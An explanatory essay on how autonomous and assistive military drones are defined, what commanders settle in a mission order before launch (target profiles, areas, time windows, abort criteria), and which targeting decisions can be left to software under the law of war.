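# Autonomous and assistive military drones: what people decide before launch and what the machine decides within the rules of engagement

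## What makes a military drone autonomous rather than assistive?

Military drones are aircraft that fly without a crew on board. Some carry only cameras, while others carry missiles or bombs. The cheapest armed drones fly into the target and explode. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that drones account for roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Most of these drones depend on a continuous link to a person who flies the aircraft, finds the target and triggers the attack. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link, most of them are useless. According to the paper, a typical strike by one small drone also takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Lost links and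 a shortage of crews are two major reasons armed forces want software to take over part of the work.

A military drone is autonomous if, once a person has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An assistive drone's software flies, searches, recommends or tracks, but a person chooses each target. States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service (2026), the US Congress's research arm, points out, and the American categories depend on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. A crude sentry gun that fires at anything moving in front of it is therefore an autonomous weapon, while a drone with excellent image recognition is not if it waits for a person to approve each target.

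### An attack as a chain of functions

An attack consists of several tasks, each of which a person or a machine has to do. A drone hunting armoured vehicles near a river, for example, must first navigate to the area, either with a pilot watching the camera picture or with an autopilot following a stored route. It must then search the area, with a pilot moving the camera or software flying a pattern. Detection means noticing that something is there, as when a person sees a shape under the trees or a recognition program marks part of the image as a probable vehicle. Identification means determining whether the object is a tank or a tractor, and whether it belongs to the enemy or to one's own side.

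The later jobs matter most morally and legally. A person or program chooses one target from several candidates. Next comes the decision to attack it now, given who and what is nearby. The weapon must then be guided to the target. A pilot can do this by hand or let software handle the last stretch, which engineers call terminal guidance. Finally, a person or program judges whether the target is out of action.

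Software can, at least in principle, do any of these eight jobs, and so can a person. Autonomy therefore belongs to a function and not to the aircraft as a whole. A drone that finds its own way across fifty kilometres of jammed countryside may leave every choice of target to its crew, and another that a pilot steers by hand to the edge of a wood may do its own choosing from there on. (To write that software "chooses" is shorthand. A program compares sensor readings with a stored description, and no person stands between the result and the strike.)

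Most definitions depend on the word "select", which does not always refer to the same step. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on autonomous weapons, treats selection as the step at which Israel's Iron Dome air defence locates and recognises an object by radar. Engagement then includes working out from the object's speed and direction whether it is worth shooting at. The US military uses the word more narrowly. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, defines target selection as identifying a particular target or group "for engagement". On that reading, software that labels a shape as a tank selects a target only when it fixes on that tank as the thing to hit.

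The functions do not all have to be inside the drone. A program on the ground can combine reports from many sensors, pick the target and send the nearest aircraft, leaving only the final step to the aircraft. CSIS argues that this commanding software should therefore count as an autonomous weapon, since it may soon select and attack targets without an operator. The argument has some force, because the 2023 directive expressly excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and officials could read that exclusion as covering a targeting program that carries no explosive. Anyone who inspects only the drone could then miss the software that chooses the target.

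### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers, lawyers and journalists usually describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon attacks a target only after a person has approved it, "on the loop" if the weapon attacks on its own unless a supervisor stops it, and "out of the loop" if it attacks without supervision. If the person does nothing because he is asleep, overloaded or cut off, a weapon with a human in the loop doesn't attack, but one with a human on the loop does.

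*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law-review article by a US Army lawyer, traces these meanings to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, but usage has since drifted. *Warfare* uses "on the loop" as another name for semi-autonomous, whereas the American directive classes a weapon that attacks on its own under supervision as autonomous. An unpublished US targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes human-in-the-loop systems as those in which "a human initiates actions", which may not mean that a human approves the target, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. These examples support the complaint in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that writers routinely conflate the more specific terms.

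### The American categories and the Red Cross definition

The directive is more precise than phrases such as "human in the loop". In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive; the definitions below come from the 2023 text.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Department allows its software to acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target, provided the operator keeps control of the decision to select the target. An autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system designed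 to let operators step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, including when the weapon has failed.

Deveraux (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, says the three categories translate easily into loop terms: a human is in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop for supervised ones, and out of the loop for autonomous ones. This works as a rough guide, but the directive's autonomous class also includes supervised weapons.

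The distinction depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". The Department of Defense gives as examples a particular flight of aircraft or a particular formation of tanks, and rules out a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. An operator who has seen six tanks on the river road and sends a drone against those six is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if software works out which of the six to hit. If the operator instead tells the same drone to attack any tank of that model it finds in the next valley, it is an autonomous weapon, even if nothing on the aircraft has changed, because the operator has described a type of target rather than picked out particular tanks.

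In a 2021 position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates or launches the weapon, it strikes when its sensor data match a general target profile, which describes what it may attack in terms a sensor can measure. The ICRC concludes that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

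The ICRC and US definitions share the same core, and under both, a weapon can be autonomous even if a supervisor can intervene. But the ICRC describes a mechanism, while the US test for a semi-autonomous weapon depends partly on what people intend. The two can therefore differ on homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch. The Pentagon counts these missiles as semi-autonomous when crews rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a different vehicle has driven into view, the missile may hit it based purely on a sensor reading, yet the missile still counts as semi-autonomous. Under the ICRC's wording, that strike seems much closer to an autonomous one. Mines also fit the ICRC's mechanism rather well, since a person lays the mine and a footstep or a passing vehicle sets it off, but the US directive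 does not apply to mines.

Four simplified drones show how the terms line up.

| Drone | What the software does | Who chooses the target | Loop term | US category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely flown into its target | Keeps the aircraft stable | Pilot or commander | In | None: the directive does not cover manually guided munitions |
| With terminal guidance | Steers the last stretch to the target | Pilot or commander | In | Semi-autonomous |
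| Proposes targets | Searches, detects, identifies and recommends | Operator, who approves or refuses each one | In | Semi-autonomous |
| Searches an area and attacks what fits a profile | All of this, and also chooses and attacks | Software, within limits people set | On if someone can stop it in time, otherwise out | Autonomous; operator-supervised if built for intervention |

The second and third drones share an American category, although their software does very different work. With the second, a person has already found the target and the machine only has to reach it. With the third, the person may see only what the machine shows him. Both are in the same category because a person makes the choice, regardless of how much he knows when he makes it.

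### How one drone changes category in flight

A drone can move between the rows of that table during one sortie. Suppose it takes off with a working link, patrols the river, sends back pictures and waits for approval before each attack, so a human is in the loop. Then jamming cuts the link. If the drone flies home, it remains assistive. If it uses terminal guidance to finish an attack on a particular truck that an operator had already approved, a person still chose the target. But if losing the link switches it into a mode where it attacks anything that matches its target profile, it becomes an autonomous weapon.

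A drone can lose human supervision without anyone deciding to remove it. An operator might watch a drone that attacks on its own, ready to veto an attack. If the link drops and the drone carries on as before, nobody can stop it. The drone is still operator-supervised by design, but in practice the human has gone from on the loop to out of the loop.

Some weapons are also designed to let the operator choose the level of human control. DiNapoli cites a description of one that can work with a human in, on or out of the loop. When the Pentagon decides whether a weapon needs senior approval, it treats one with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no mode intended for autonomous use. This is sensible for procurement, but describing a particular attack requires knowing which mode the drone was in and whether its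 communications link was working.

### Where does one draw the loop?

Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer who was his service's first chief responsible AI ethics officer, thinks people should stop using the loop terms. Deveraux quotes him as saying that the framework "muddles more than it clarifies", because whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws it. DiNapoli gives the example of a car on adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver, who steers and switches the system on and off, is in the loop if it covers all of driving, but is on the loop if it covers only speed and distance, which the driver just monitors. DiNapoli finds the same problem with the uncrewed "wingman" aircraft that the US Air Force is developing, to which a fighter pilot would call plays. That pilot could be considered in the loop, but some would say on it, and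 DiNapoli cites a former NATO secretary general who regards a person giving only the initial order as out of it.

DiNapoli's second complaint, which seems at least as serious, is that the labels set no standard for the quality of the human's part. A person who studies a target for ten minutes and a person who taps "approve" every three seconds are both in the loop. The labels also hide the work people do earlier. Deveraux bases his position on that work, arguing that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them their missions and decide when and where to use them.

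Deveraux's objection is a good one, but his conclusion goes too far. If designing and dispatching a weapon were enough to control it, almost every weapon would be under human control, including landmines, and the word "control" would no longer mark the difference people are worried about. A commander who sends a drone to attack any tank in a valley for the next hour has chosen the type of target, the place and the time, but not the particular tank, and she may never learn that it was parked beside a farmhouse. The terms can account for both what she chose and what she didn't if we specify what the loop covers. In the definitions above, it covers only the attack on a particular target, so the terms don't describe how well people did their work beforehand. Deveraux himself grants that the framework may help people understand a weapon's characteristics, but he objects to using it to decide how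 commanders should employ one.

### Law, rules of engagement and intent

The limits that people set before launch come from three places. The law of war, which lawyers also call international humanitarian law, consists of treaties and customary rules that bind every side. Three of its principles matter most for choosing targets:

- Distinction: attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
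- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precaution: take all feasible care to verify the target and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority that say when, where, against whom and how its forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law of war but never looser. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation it should produce, and it guides subordinates when the plan fails. The Department of Defense mentions the law of war, rules of engagement and commander's intent together when it defines an unintended engagement, but its directive doesn't define any of the three.

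At the river, the law forbids an attack on an ambulance taking wounded soldiers across the bridge. The rules of engagement might also forbid striking any vehicle within 300 metres of the bridge without permission from brigade headquarters, even a tank that the law would allow a drone to attack. The commander's intent might be to keep the enemy's armour on the far bank until dawn so that her own column can escape along the river road. If a drone destroys a lone enemy tank on that road, a kilometre from the bridge and with no civilians nearby, the strike breaks no law or rule of engagement, but it works against the commander's intent because the wreck blocks her column's way out.

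## What do commanders decide before launch?

The drone on the river road spoiled the commander's plan because nobody had turned that plan into a limit the software could apply. Such limits belong in the mission order, the full set of instructions and limits that people load into a drone before launch. Planners can write one from a mission template, a reusable form with blanks for details such as the target, place and time. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) think tank, former US deputy secretary of defence Robert Work argues that a human chain of command must set objectives, methods, rules of engagement, special instructions and express limits for any weapon with autonomous functions. These instructions matter more for a drone that attacks on its own, because people may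 be unable to correct them in flight.

The order below is fictional. Helicopters will cross the river at 05:15 to collect wounded soldiers, and enemy air-defence radars somewhere on the far side could guide missiles at the helicopters. Jamming makes the radio link unreliable, so the commander sends a drone that carries two small missiles and can attack without approval. Deveraux considers hunting air-defence radars the most straightforward offensive job for autonomous weapons, because the radars give off distinctive signals but finding them takes long searches over enemy territory.

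| Part of the order | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Objective | Stop air-defence radars from guiding missiles at the helicopters that cross at 05:15 |
| Target profile | Vehicle-mounted air-defence radars of two listed types, if both the radar signal and the camera picture match; nothing else |
| Area | One square, 10 km by 10 km, beyond the river; no attacks on the way there or back |
| Time window | 04:30 to 05:10 |
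| Number of attacks | Two at most; a miss counts as an attack |
| Forbidden places and objects | The hospital and everything within 1 km of it; the civilian airfield and its radar; anything that carries a red cross |
| Level of autonomy | Attack without further approval, except within 2 km of the village, where the operator must approve each attack |
| Abort criteria | Break off an attack if a car, bus or ambulance is within 200 m of the target; break off the mission if the drone loses track of its position or the operator recalls it |
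| Fallback plan | If the link fails, search only where no approval is necessary. At 05:10, or after a mission abort, fly home by a set route. If that is impossible, come down in a marked empty field with the missiles made safe |
| Signature | Brigade commander, at 04:10, on intelligence from 03:30 and with authority from division |

### Purpose and target

The objective records the purpose of the attack. Here, the commander wants to silence radars so that the helicopters can get through. If she had written only "destroy air-defence radars", the drone could fire both missiles at radars too far from the flight path to matter, completing its task but leaving the helicopters exposed. Software that matches signals to a stored list won't correct for that, but planners can use the objective to set the other entries, as they did here by closing the window five minutes before the helicopters arrive.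 The objective also determines the military advantage that the commander must weigh against the expected harm to civilians. Attacking a radar that threatens a rescue flight may justify more risk to civilians than attacking one in a repair yard.

The target profile describes, in terms the sensors can detect, what commanders have judged lawful and worth attacking. According to CNAS, older American weapons compared what they sensed with a library of approved targets and did not attack anything outside it. A vague profile can match things that commanders did not mean to attack. Deveraux suggests that a drone could look for enemy command posts by searching for tents with heavy electromagnetic emissions, but a field hospital with radios and generators might fit that description. He also imagines drones above an enemy supply route that attack when they find three or more vehicles together, and an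 aid convoy on the same road would match. Elsewhere he suggests that policy could rule out wheeled vehicles that are easy to confuse with civilian ones, which would exclude most supply trucks. Radars are an easier case, but civilian airfields have them too, so the invented order requires a match on two different sensors and names the airfield separately.

Even a precise profile describes only what a target looks like. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, gives the example of recognition software that reports 95 percent confidence in an enemy truck. That figure measures how well the picture fits the software's model, so it can stay at 95 percent when the enemy has set out cardboard wheels as a decoy and there is no truck. A commander who signs a profile therefore needs to know its test conditions, including the weather.

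Which targets are worth attacking can also change within a morning. Artillery staffs already use an attack-guidance matrix, a table of instructions for each phase of an operation and each type of munition. Deveraux would model the target limits for autonomous weapons on it. In the example, a radar is worth a missile before the helicopters cross, but once they have returned, the commander might prefer to leave it alone and monitor its signals.

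### Area, time and the kill box

The area and time window a commander sets reflect how well she thinks she knows a place and how long she expects that knowledge to hold. Good boundaries can make up for fairly crude software. CNAS describes CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that sat on the deep seabed and released a torpedo at submarines. The risk of hitting the wrong thing was very low because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine did not attack surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. A 2018 US working paper, quoted by Deveraux, applies similar reasoning on land. If a system can operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex, and the whole complex is a military objective, then using it resembles shelling the complex with artillery. This reasoning does not apply to the invented square, which contains a village and a hospital.

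Larger search areas and longer missions raise the risk of unintended attacks, and partly for that reason at least one American weapon never entered service. In the 1990s the Pentagon developed LOCAAS, a small flying munition designed to find missile launchers that fired and then moved. It could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and destroy whatever matched its target library. The invented square covers about 60 percent of that area. CNAS reports that although the tests went well, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer, and that a data link to a human operator would have added cost and new weaknesses.

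If the order gave the area as "beyond the river", the drone could follow a promising signal into the sector of a neighbouring unit that doesn't know about it. If it gave the time as "before the helicopters cross", a delay to the helicopters would extend the hunt without anyone deciding to extend it. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) treats duration and extent as a separate category of risk, because a mission that runs too long or ranges too far can invalidate the assessment people made beforehand.

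Armed forces have limited attacks in this way for decades. A kill box is an area on a shared grid that a headquarters opens to fire for a set time, after agreeing with the other forces on who may attack there and how. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces the idea to the late 1970s, when planners in South Korea and West Germany drew grids to coordinate bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery. It describes the purpose as coordinating in advance so that crews can strike quickly.

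A square on a map in a mission template amounts to permission to fire only if a headquarters has done the checking. In Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and 2003, American forces used "killbox", in one word, for any square of the reference grid. The squares helped pilots navigate and keep apart, but the term did not imply any coordination. The 2005 manual went back to two words and moved the kill box towards a formal measure for coordinating fire. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) suggests that attempts to refine the procedures may have confused the services. The revised procedures are in the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), which the services do not release to the public.

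### Limits, exceptions and ways out

Commanders cap the number of attacks based on how much destruction the objective is worth and how much error they will risk before a person looks again. The cap mainly limits the damage from mistakes in the profile. If the profile also fits a farm machine that nobody thought of, a drone with two missiles and a limit of two attacks can destroy two of those machines, whereas thirty drones with no limit could destroy them across the whole district. The order also needs to specify whether "two attacks" means two missiles, two radars, or as many missiles as it takes to destroy two radars, and whether drones in a group get two attacks each or share them.

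The commander lists the places and objects she will not put at risk, even to hit a valid target. The older way to protect a place is a no-fire area, which prohibits fire into it and is the opposite of a kill box. Deveraux suggests restrictive fire areas over dense towns and mentions a possible ban on using autonomous weapons against people. Places are easier to specify than objects, because a hospital has fixed coordinates, while the drone has to recognise an ambulance wherever it is. Software cannot apply an entry such as "avoid populated areas" until somebody decides how many houses make an area populated. A boundary also needs a margin, because a missile that lands ten metres outside a hospital's fence will still damage the building.

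The level of autonomy records which decisions the commander has kept for people. Stumborg and colleagues want this level to be adjustable, so that people can reduce it when they can tolerate less risk. In the example, the commander keeps every decision to attack near the village for people and delegates the rest to the machine. The wording "under operator supervision where possible" would be dangerous because it doesn't specify what happens when supervision is impossible, so in a jammed valley the level of autonomy would depend on the jamming rather than on her decision.

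With abort criteria, commanders try to specify before launch what would change their minds, which a person would otherwise decide on the spot. "Abort if civilians are at risk" states the right concern, but software can check only for things it can detect, so the criteria need to say what to detect, at what distance and with what certainty. Writing out these details exposes omissions. The invented order lists cars, buses and ambulances but not a farmer on foot. Either the commander judged that a farmer was unlikely to be there before dawn, or nobody thought of him, and the order does not show which.

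Before launch, the commander must decide what the drone will do if it can't complete its mission, based on which losses would be more acceptable. A drone that returns home may lead the enemy to its launch site, one that self-destructs is lost and may start a fire, and one that lands may be captured. Deveraux reads American policy as requiring a weapon that can't finish within its limits to get new instructions from an operator, and to return to base or self-destruct if it can't get them. "Return to base" isn't specific enough if the base has moved overnight or if friendly gunners don't expect a drone from that direction.

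### Who signs, and at what level?

The signature records who accepts responsibility for all the other entries. Without a clear signature, the intelligence officer and the legal adviser can each assume that the other checked the hospital boundary. According to Work, anyone who authorises such a weapon must also know enough about its expected performance, the intended target, the surroundings and the presence of civilians to judge whether the attack is lawful.

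Deveraux turns this into a checklist that staffs would have to complete when planning to use an autonomous weapon. The first part covers flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. In the second, operational commanders narrow the Pentagon's general target restrictions to suit the weapon and phase. In the third, they state in the unit's orders why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon, for instance because jamming has cut communications or the unit has no air support. The third part may be the most useful, since someone has to give a reason that others can dispute. The invented order would be hard to justify under it if a clear link and a spare pilot were available at the river.

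Deveraux would let the authority to release the weapon vary with the weapon and the theatre, as it already does for the Army Tactical Missile System and for mines scattered by artillery or aircraft. The most controversial weapons, which would operate deep in enemy territory, might need approval from a division or a joint task force, while brigades or even battalions could release less controversial ones. He warns against reserving every release for the secretary of war or a theatre commander, because that would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon that hardly anyone could use. A request that passes through four levels of headquarters could also easily take longer than a 40-minute window allows. But the officers closest to the fighting have the strongest reasons to accept a doubtful target. Deveraux himself says that a force in danger of being overrun needs less certainty about its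 targets than one planning a strike where civilians may be present. It therefore seems wise to let a higher headquarters fix some entries, such as the forbidden places, and to leave the area and the timing to the brigade.

The weak point of Deveraux's scheme is its standard for human judgement. He wants policy to affirm that a trained and certified staff has exercised the "appropriate" human judgement the Pentagon requires if it has planned a legal attack. But a staff can fill in every box on a form carelessly, and even a careful staff can be wrong about the village. Certification makes carelessness less likely. Deveraux also wants units to investigate unintended attacks and share what they learn, possibly through a database like the one for aviation accidents. Those measures improve later orders, but they don't establish that anyone thought hard about the current one.

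Stumborg and colleagues at the research organisation CNA collected 565 questions from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. Commanders could use these questions as a risk checklist before an operation. One question is whether the system can report its own malfunctions to the operator. If it can't, the mission can still go ahead, but the commander must reduce that risk or knowingly accept it. The researchers expect only some of the questions to apply to any one use, and nobody will answer all 565 before a 40-minute sortie. Staffs could answer most of them once for a mission template, then return before each launch to the few that depend on that day's weather, jamming and civilians.

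### Directives modelled on medicine

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, writes that some autonomous systems act faster than people can follow, while others do so little for so long that people stop paying attention. She proposes that commanders deliberate earlier, while they can still consult experts and take time to think. They would then set out what a system may do while nobody can intervene in a document called an "advance control directive". She modelled it on advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

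To prepare one, a commander would work through simulations with legal advisers, engineers, decision scientists and operational experts. Devitt would slow down fast systems in simulation so that people can examine each decision, and speed up slow ones. Before the radar mission, the commander would probably have discovered the farmer by watching the same 40 minutes many times, with the radar in a different spot, an ambulance on the road or fog over the square.

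Devitt lists nine things that a directive might contain:

- a description of the system, with its weak points;
- the terrain, weather and other conditions in which it can work;
- the missions and limits that the directive authorises;
- the legal and other rules that apply;
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
- who answers for what, from the manufacturer to soldiers near the machine;
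- safety procedures;
- how to handle and recover a damaged machine;
- what records the machine must keep for later review.

Much of what commanders decide before launch belongs in a template more than in the order for one sortie. Devitt expects the first directive for a new weapon to be laborious and later ones to draw on a growing library. The commander who prepares and signs a directive would need to know the system intimately. More senior leaders could work from a summary of the main decision points, but the higher commander would generally accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

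Devitt also borrows a condition from medical law, under which a patient's directive loses validity if doctors gave the patient misleading or insufficient information. She applies it to a commander who signs after seeing only the facts that suit someone's agenda. In her view, that commander did not decide freely enough to bear moral responsibility. Suppose the staff at the river knew the camera software had failed its tests in fog and left that out of the briefing. The brigade commander would still have signed the order, but on Devitt's account much of the blame would have moved to the people who briefed her.

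Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives, which date from the 1970s, have a discouraging record in medicine. They have been of some use, for example to patients with dementia and to elderly New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic, but she cites extensive evidence that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and people find it very hard to discuss the possibilities in enough depth. She replies that machines are easier cases than patients, because people can restrict them to a small set of acceptable functions and they will not change their minds.

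This solves only part of the problem, because a drone can follow its directive faithfully and still meet events that the people who wrote it didn't foresee, which happens at least as much in war as in illness. Devitt gives an example from the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster at Goose Green. The comparison with medical directives also fails on who bears the risk, since a commander, unlike a patient, is deciding about other people's bodies. Devitt answers that commanders risk moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong, but that is a different order of risk from being hit by a missile. She presents the directive as a proposal for others to develop, without specific legal requirements, and argues only that any use of an autonomous weapon that people consider justified should have such a document behind it.

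### Tying autonomy to a map

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an article for West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war, Michael Carey disputes the assumption made so far that one set of instructions can serve for a whole flight. Carey, president of the American Society for AI, uses "program" to mean everything that people instruct a system to do before it attacks: the classes of target, the rules for engaging them and the level of autonomy. He says that choosing a program is a real act of judgement and that this approach already works at sea. The commander of a warship with the Aegis air-defence system selects among prepared programs for different threats instead of approving every interception.

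He has three objections to relying on the program alone. A warship is slow, mostly defensive and full of people, so it can wait for its commander to choose a program, whereas the right program for a swarm of fast attack drones may change from block to block and hour to hour. Even a single drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon and an empty stretch of enemy ground in one flight. If the commander sets the program to suit the village, she loses most of the benefit of autonomy while the drone is over the empty ground. Changing the program in flight requires a working link, and commanders often use autonomy because they lack one.

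Carey proposes that commanders put part of the decision into a map. Testers would give each system a certified rating for each program, based on how much confidence it deserves. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, classify the risk in each and set a temporary limit on autonomy there. In a cell without civilians or friendly troops, a drone with the right rating could attack a defined class of target on its own. In a cell with a hospital, the limit would be lower, so only a system with a higher rating could choose targets and any other would need direct human control. The drone would carry the map and change mode without a message from anyone when it crossed a cell boundary or its clock reached a set time.

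A clock and an inertial navigation system, which works out position from the aircraft's movements, keep working when the enemy jams radio and satellite signals. Inertial navigation drifts, but engineers can measure by how much, and Carey would not let a system act autonomously in any cell where its position is too uncertain. When a window expires, the drone switches to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation. The invented order already has a crude version of this map, with one ceiling around the village and another for the rest of the square.

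The map's best feature is that it records who set each boundary, when they set it and when it expires. After a bad strike, investigators can use this record to ask whether the commander classified the cell properly and whether the system deserved its rating. They could learn far less from an order to "search beyond the river".

### When the map is out of date

Carey argues that staffs already produce the intelligence such a map requires, but the history of kill boxes gives some reason to doubt that they could pass it on well. According to Fillman and DeFore, the US services found in 2020 that the standard digital code for a kill box had never worked in the system that produces the official order dividing up the airspace, because that system still used a 2004 data format. The 2014 and 2018 manuals had therefore given instructions that units could not carry out on their digital systems. A test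 in 2021 produced a workable method, but staffs still had to track by hand whether each kill box was open or closed. The equipment may have improved since Fillman and DeFore wrote in 2022. Carey's cells would have to carry more information than a kill box does, and the drones would depend on that information being correct.

In the opening phase of past large operations, headquarters revised the airspace order up to 12 times a day, or once every two hours on average, so the whole radar mission could begin and end between two revisions.

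The map works well for hospitals because they stay where they are, but people move. The commander relies on intelligence from 03:30, and the last possible attack comes at 05:10, a hundred minutes later. Someone walking at five kilometres an hour covers more than eight kilometres in that time, so a family that was well outside the square when the staff classified it could be near the middle. A car at 30 kilometres an hour crosses the entire square in 20 minutes. An expiry time limits how old a classification can get, but it does not account for people who move before it expires. The commander also cannot correct the map if the link is down, so Carey's third objection to programs applies to the map as well. For moving civilians, the order still depends on its abort criteria and on whether the drone's sensors can pick out a family in the dark.

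Smaller cells let the commander match her settings to the ground more closely, but they take more work and go out of date sooner, since a person on foot crosses a one-kilometre cell in 12 minutes. Carey expects software to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome maps drafted by software, provided that people still decide, at a scale that leaves them time to deliberate. Covering the invented square would take a hundred cells of one square kilometre. With 40 minutes between the intelligence report and her signature, the commander could give each cell 24 seconds, which is close to the hurried approval of single targets that Carey condemns in operators. Larger cells would give her more time for each one, but they would put the hospital and the empty fields around it under the same ceiling, and she would again have to set the whole area's ceiling cautiously enough for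 the hospital.

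## Which decisions within the rules can be left to the drone?

However finely the commander divides the square into cells, some decisions remain for the 40 minutes when the drone searches for radars. People can settle the easiest ones before take-off, because the answer doesn't depend on what the drone finds. For others, the answer depends on something a sensor can measure, such as a distance or a radio frequency, so people can write a rule and let software apply it. The hardest decisions depend on what a situation means. A raised arm can be a surrender or a signal to a comrade, and people writing a rule at 04:10 have to guess which it will be.

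| Decision after launch | How people can settle it |
|---|---|
| Which route to fly | In advance |
| How to search | In advance |
| Does this object fit the profile? | By sensor, once people have written the profile |
| Which target comes first? | In advance, by a ranking that uses sensor data |
| When to attack | By clock and sensor, unless waiting has a serious cost |
| Would civilian harm be excessive? | In advance for a small, well-known area and a short time; otherwise by judgement on the spot |
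| Is someone surrendering or wounded? | Mostly by judgement on the spot |
| Does an approaching force show hostile intent? | By sensor for some aircraft; by judgement on the spot for most people and vehicles |

### Route, search and recognition

The choice of route is easy to leave to software because planners already know where villages, hospitals and friendly guns are. A bad route may lead to the loss of the drone, but it doesn't put anyone under attack.

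Search patterns are nearly as easy to leave to the drone. In the early 1980s the US Navy fielded an anti-ship version of its Tomahawk missile, which crews could fire towards ships they couldn't see. CNAS explains that if the missile found nothing at the estimated range, it began a radar search of the area the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. The size of that area could be calculated from speed and time, so the search needed no judgement in flight. But the pattern affects who is at risk. A drone that searches roads before fields will meet more traffic, and planners should consider that when they choose the pattern.

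Once people have written a target profile, sensors can determine whether an object fits it. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, argues that a machine can look for a signature specific to military objects, such as radio frequencies that civilian objects generally don't emit, without having to work out whether something is a military objective. Many states have used weapons that detect enemy radars by their signals. People make the legal judgement when they decide that anything with the signature is a lawful target. Software sometimes gets the match wrong, and even a correct match shows only what the object is, not whether, for example, a radar's crew has surrendered.

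### Which target first, and when?

American weapons have long used software to rank targets and time shots, according to CNAS. In one extreme case, a bomb dispenser releases 40 small munitions, called skeets, over a group of armoured vehicles. Each skeet finds a vehicle with laser and infrared sensors and attacks it. US forces used the weapon in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Because a person has already chosen the whole group as the target, it makes little legal difference which vehicle a skeet hits.

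The order of attack matters more when the targets differ in value. At the river, planners could rank the radars by their distance from the helicopters' flight path, which the drone can measure. This ranking would be wrong if the nearest radar had no missiles left to guide, and the drone probably couldn't tell. The drone would then waste one of its two attacks and might leave the helicopters exposed, but it would still have hit a lawful target.

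The timing of an attack is harder to leave to the drone when waiting is risky. Suppose the drone finds a radar at 05:08 with a car 150 metres away. Under the invented order it must break off, and if the car stays there for two minutes, the attack window closes with the radar still working. An officer watching the scene might accept the risk to the car, or might radio the helicopters to wait. The commander gave up both options when she wrote a 200-metre rule without exceptions. The rule may well be right, but she wrote it without knowing that this car would be there.

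### Is the expected harm to civilians excessive?

Proportionality is hard to calculate because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Sensors can count people and measure distances, but they can't determine how many lives disabling a radar is worth. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), calls it highly controversial whether robots will ever be capable of such calculations.

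The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) argues that a commander can comply with the proportionality rule by judging, before she activates the weapon, that the risk to civilians won't be excessive compared with the advantage she expects. The paper's example is a system that shoots down incoming projectiles. She could rate the risk as minimal if the system reliably fires only at projectiles and its rounds destroy themselves in flight when they miss. Even then, the United States wants commanders to take further feasible precautions.

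When a commander activates a weapon, her judgement has to cover every attack it might make. Those attacks are much alike for a gun that fires at incoming rockets, but they can differ widely for a drone with a hundred square kilometres to search. Suppose the staff think a radar is equally likely to be in any of twenty places, of which nineteen are empty fields and one is a farmyard where a family of five is asleep. An attack on the farmyard would endanger five people, but the average across the twenty places is a quarter of a person, which could seem acceptable for protecting helicopters on a rescue flight. The commander can avoid relying on this average by judging the worst attack that her limits allow. If she wouldn't approve a strike on the farmyard, she has to exclude it or write abort criteria that the drone can apply there with its sensors.

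One point in the 2019 paper seems to support this stricter test. The paper notes that the legal requirements apply to attacks, and that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. If so, the question of whether each strike is proportionate could still arise after launch, when there may be no person in a position to answer it.
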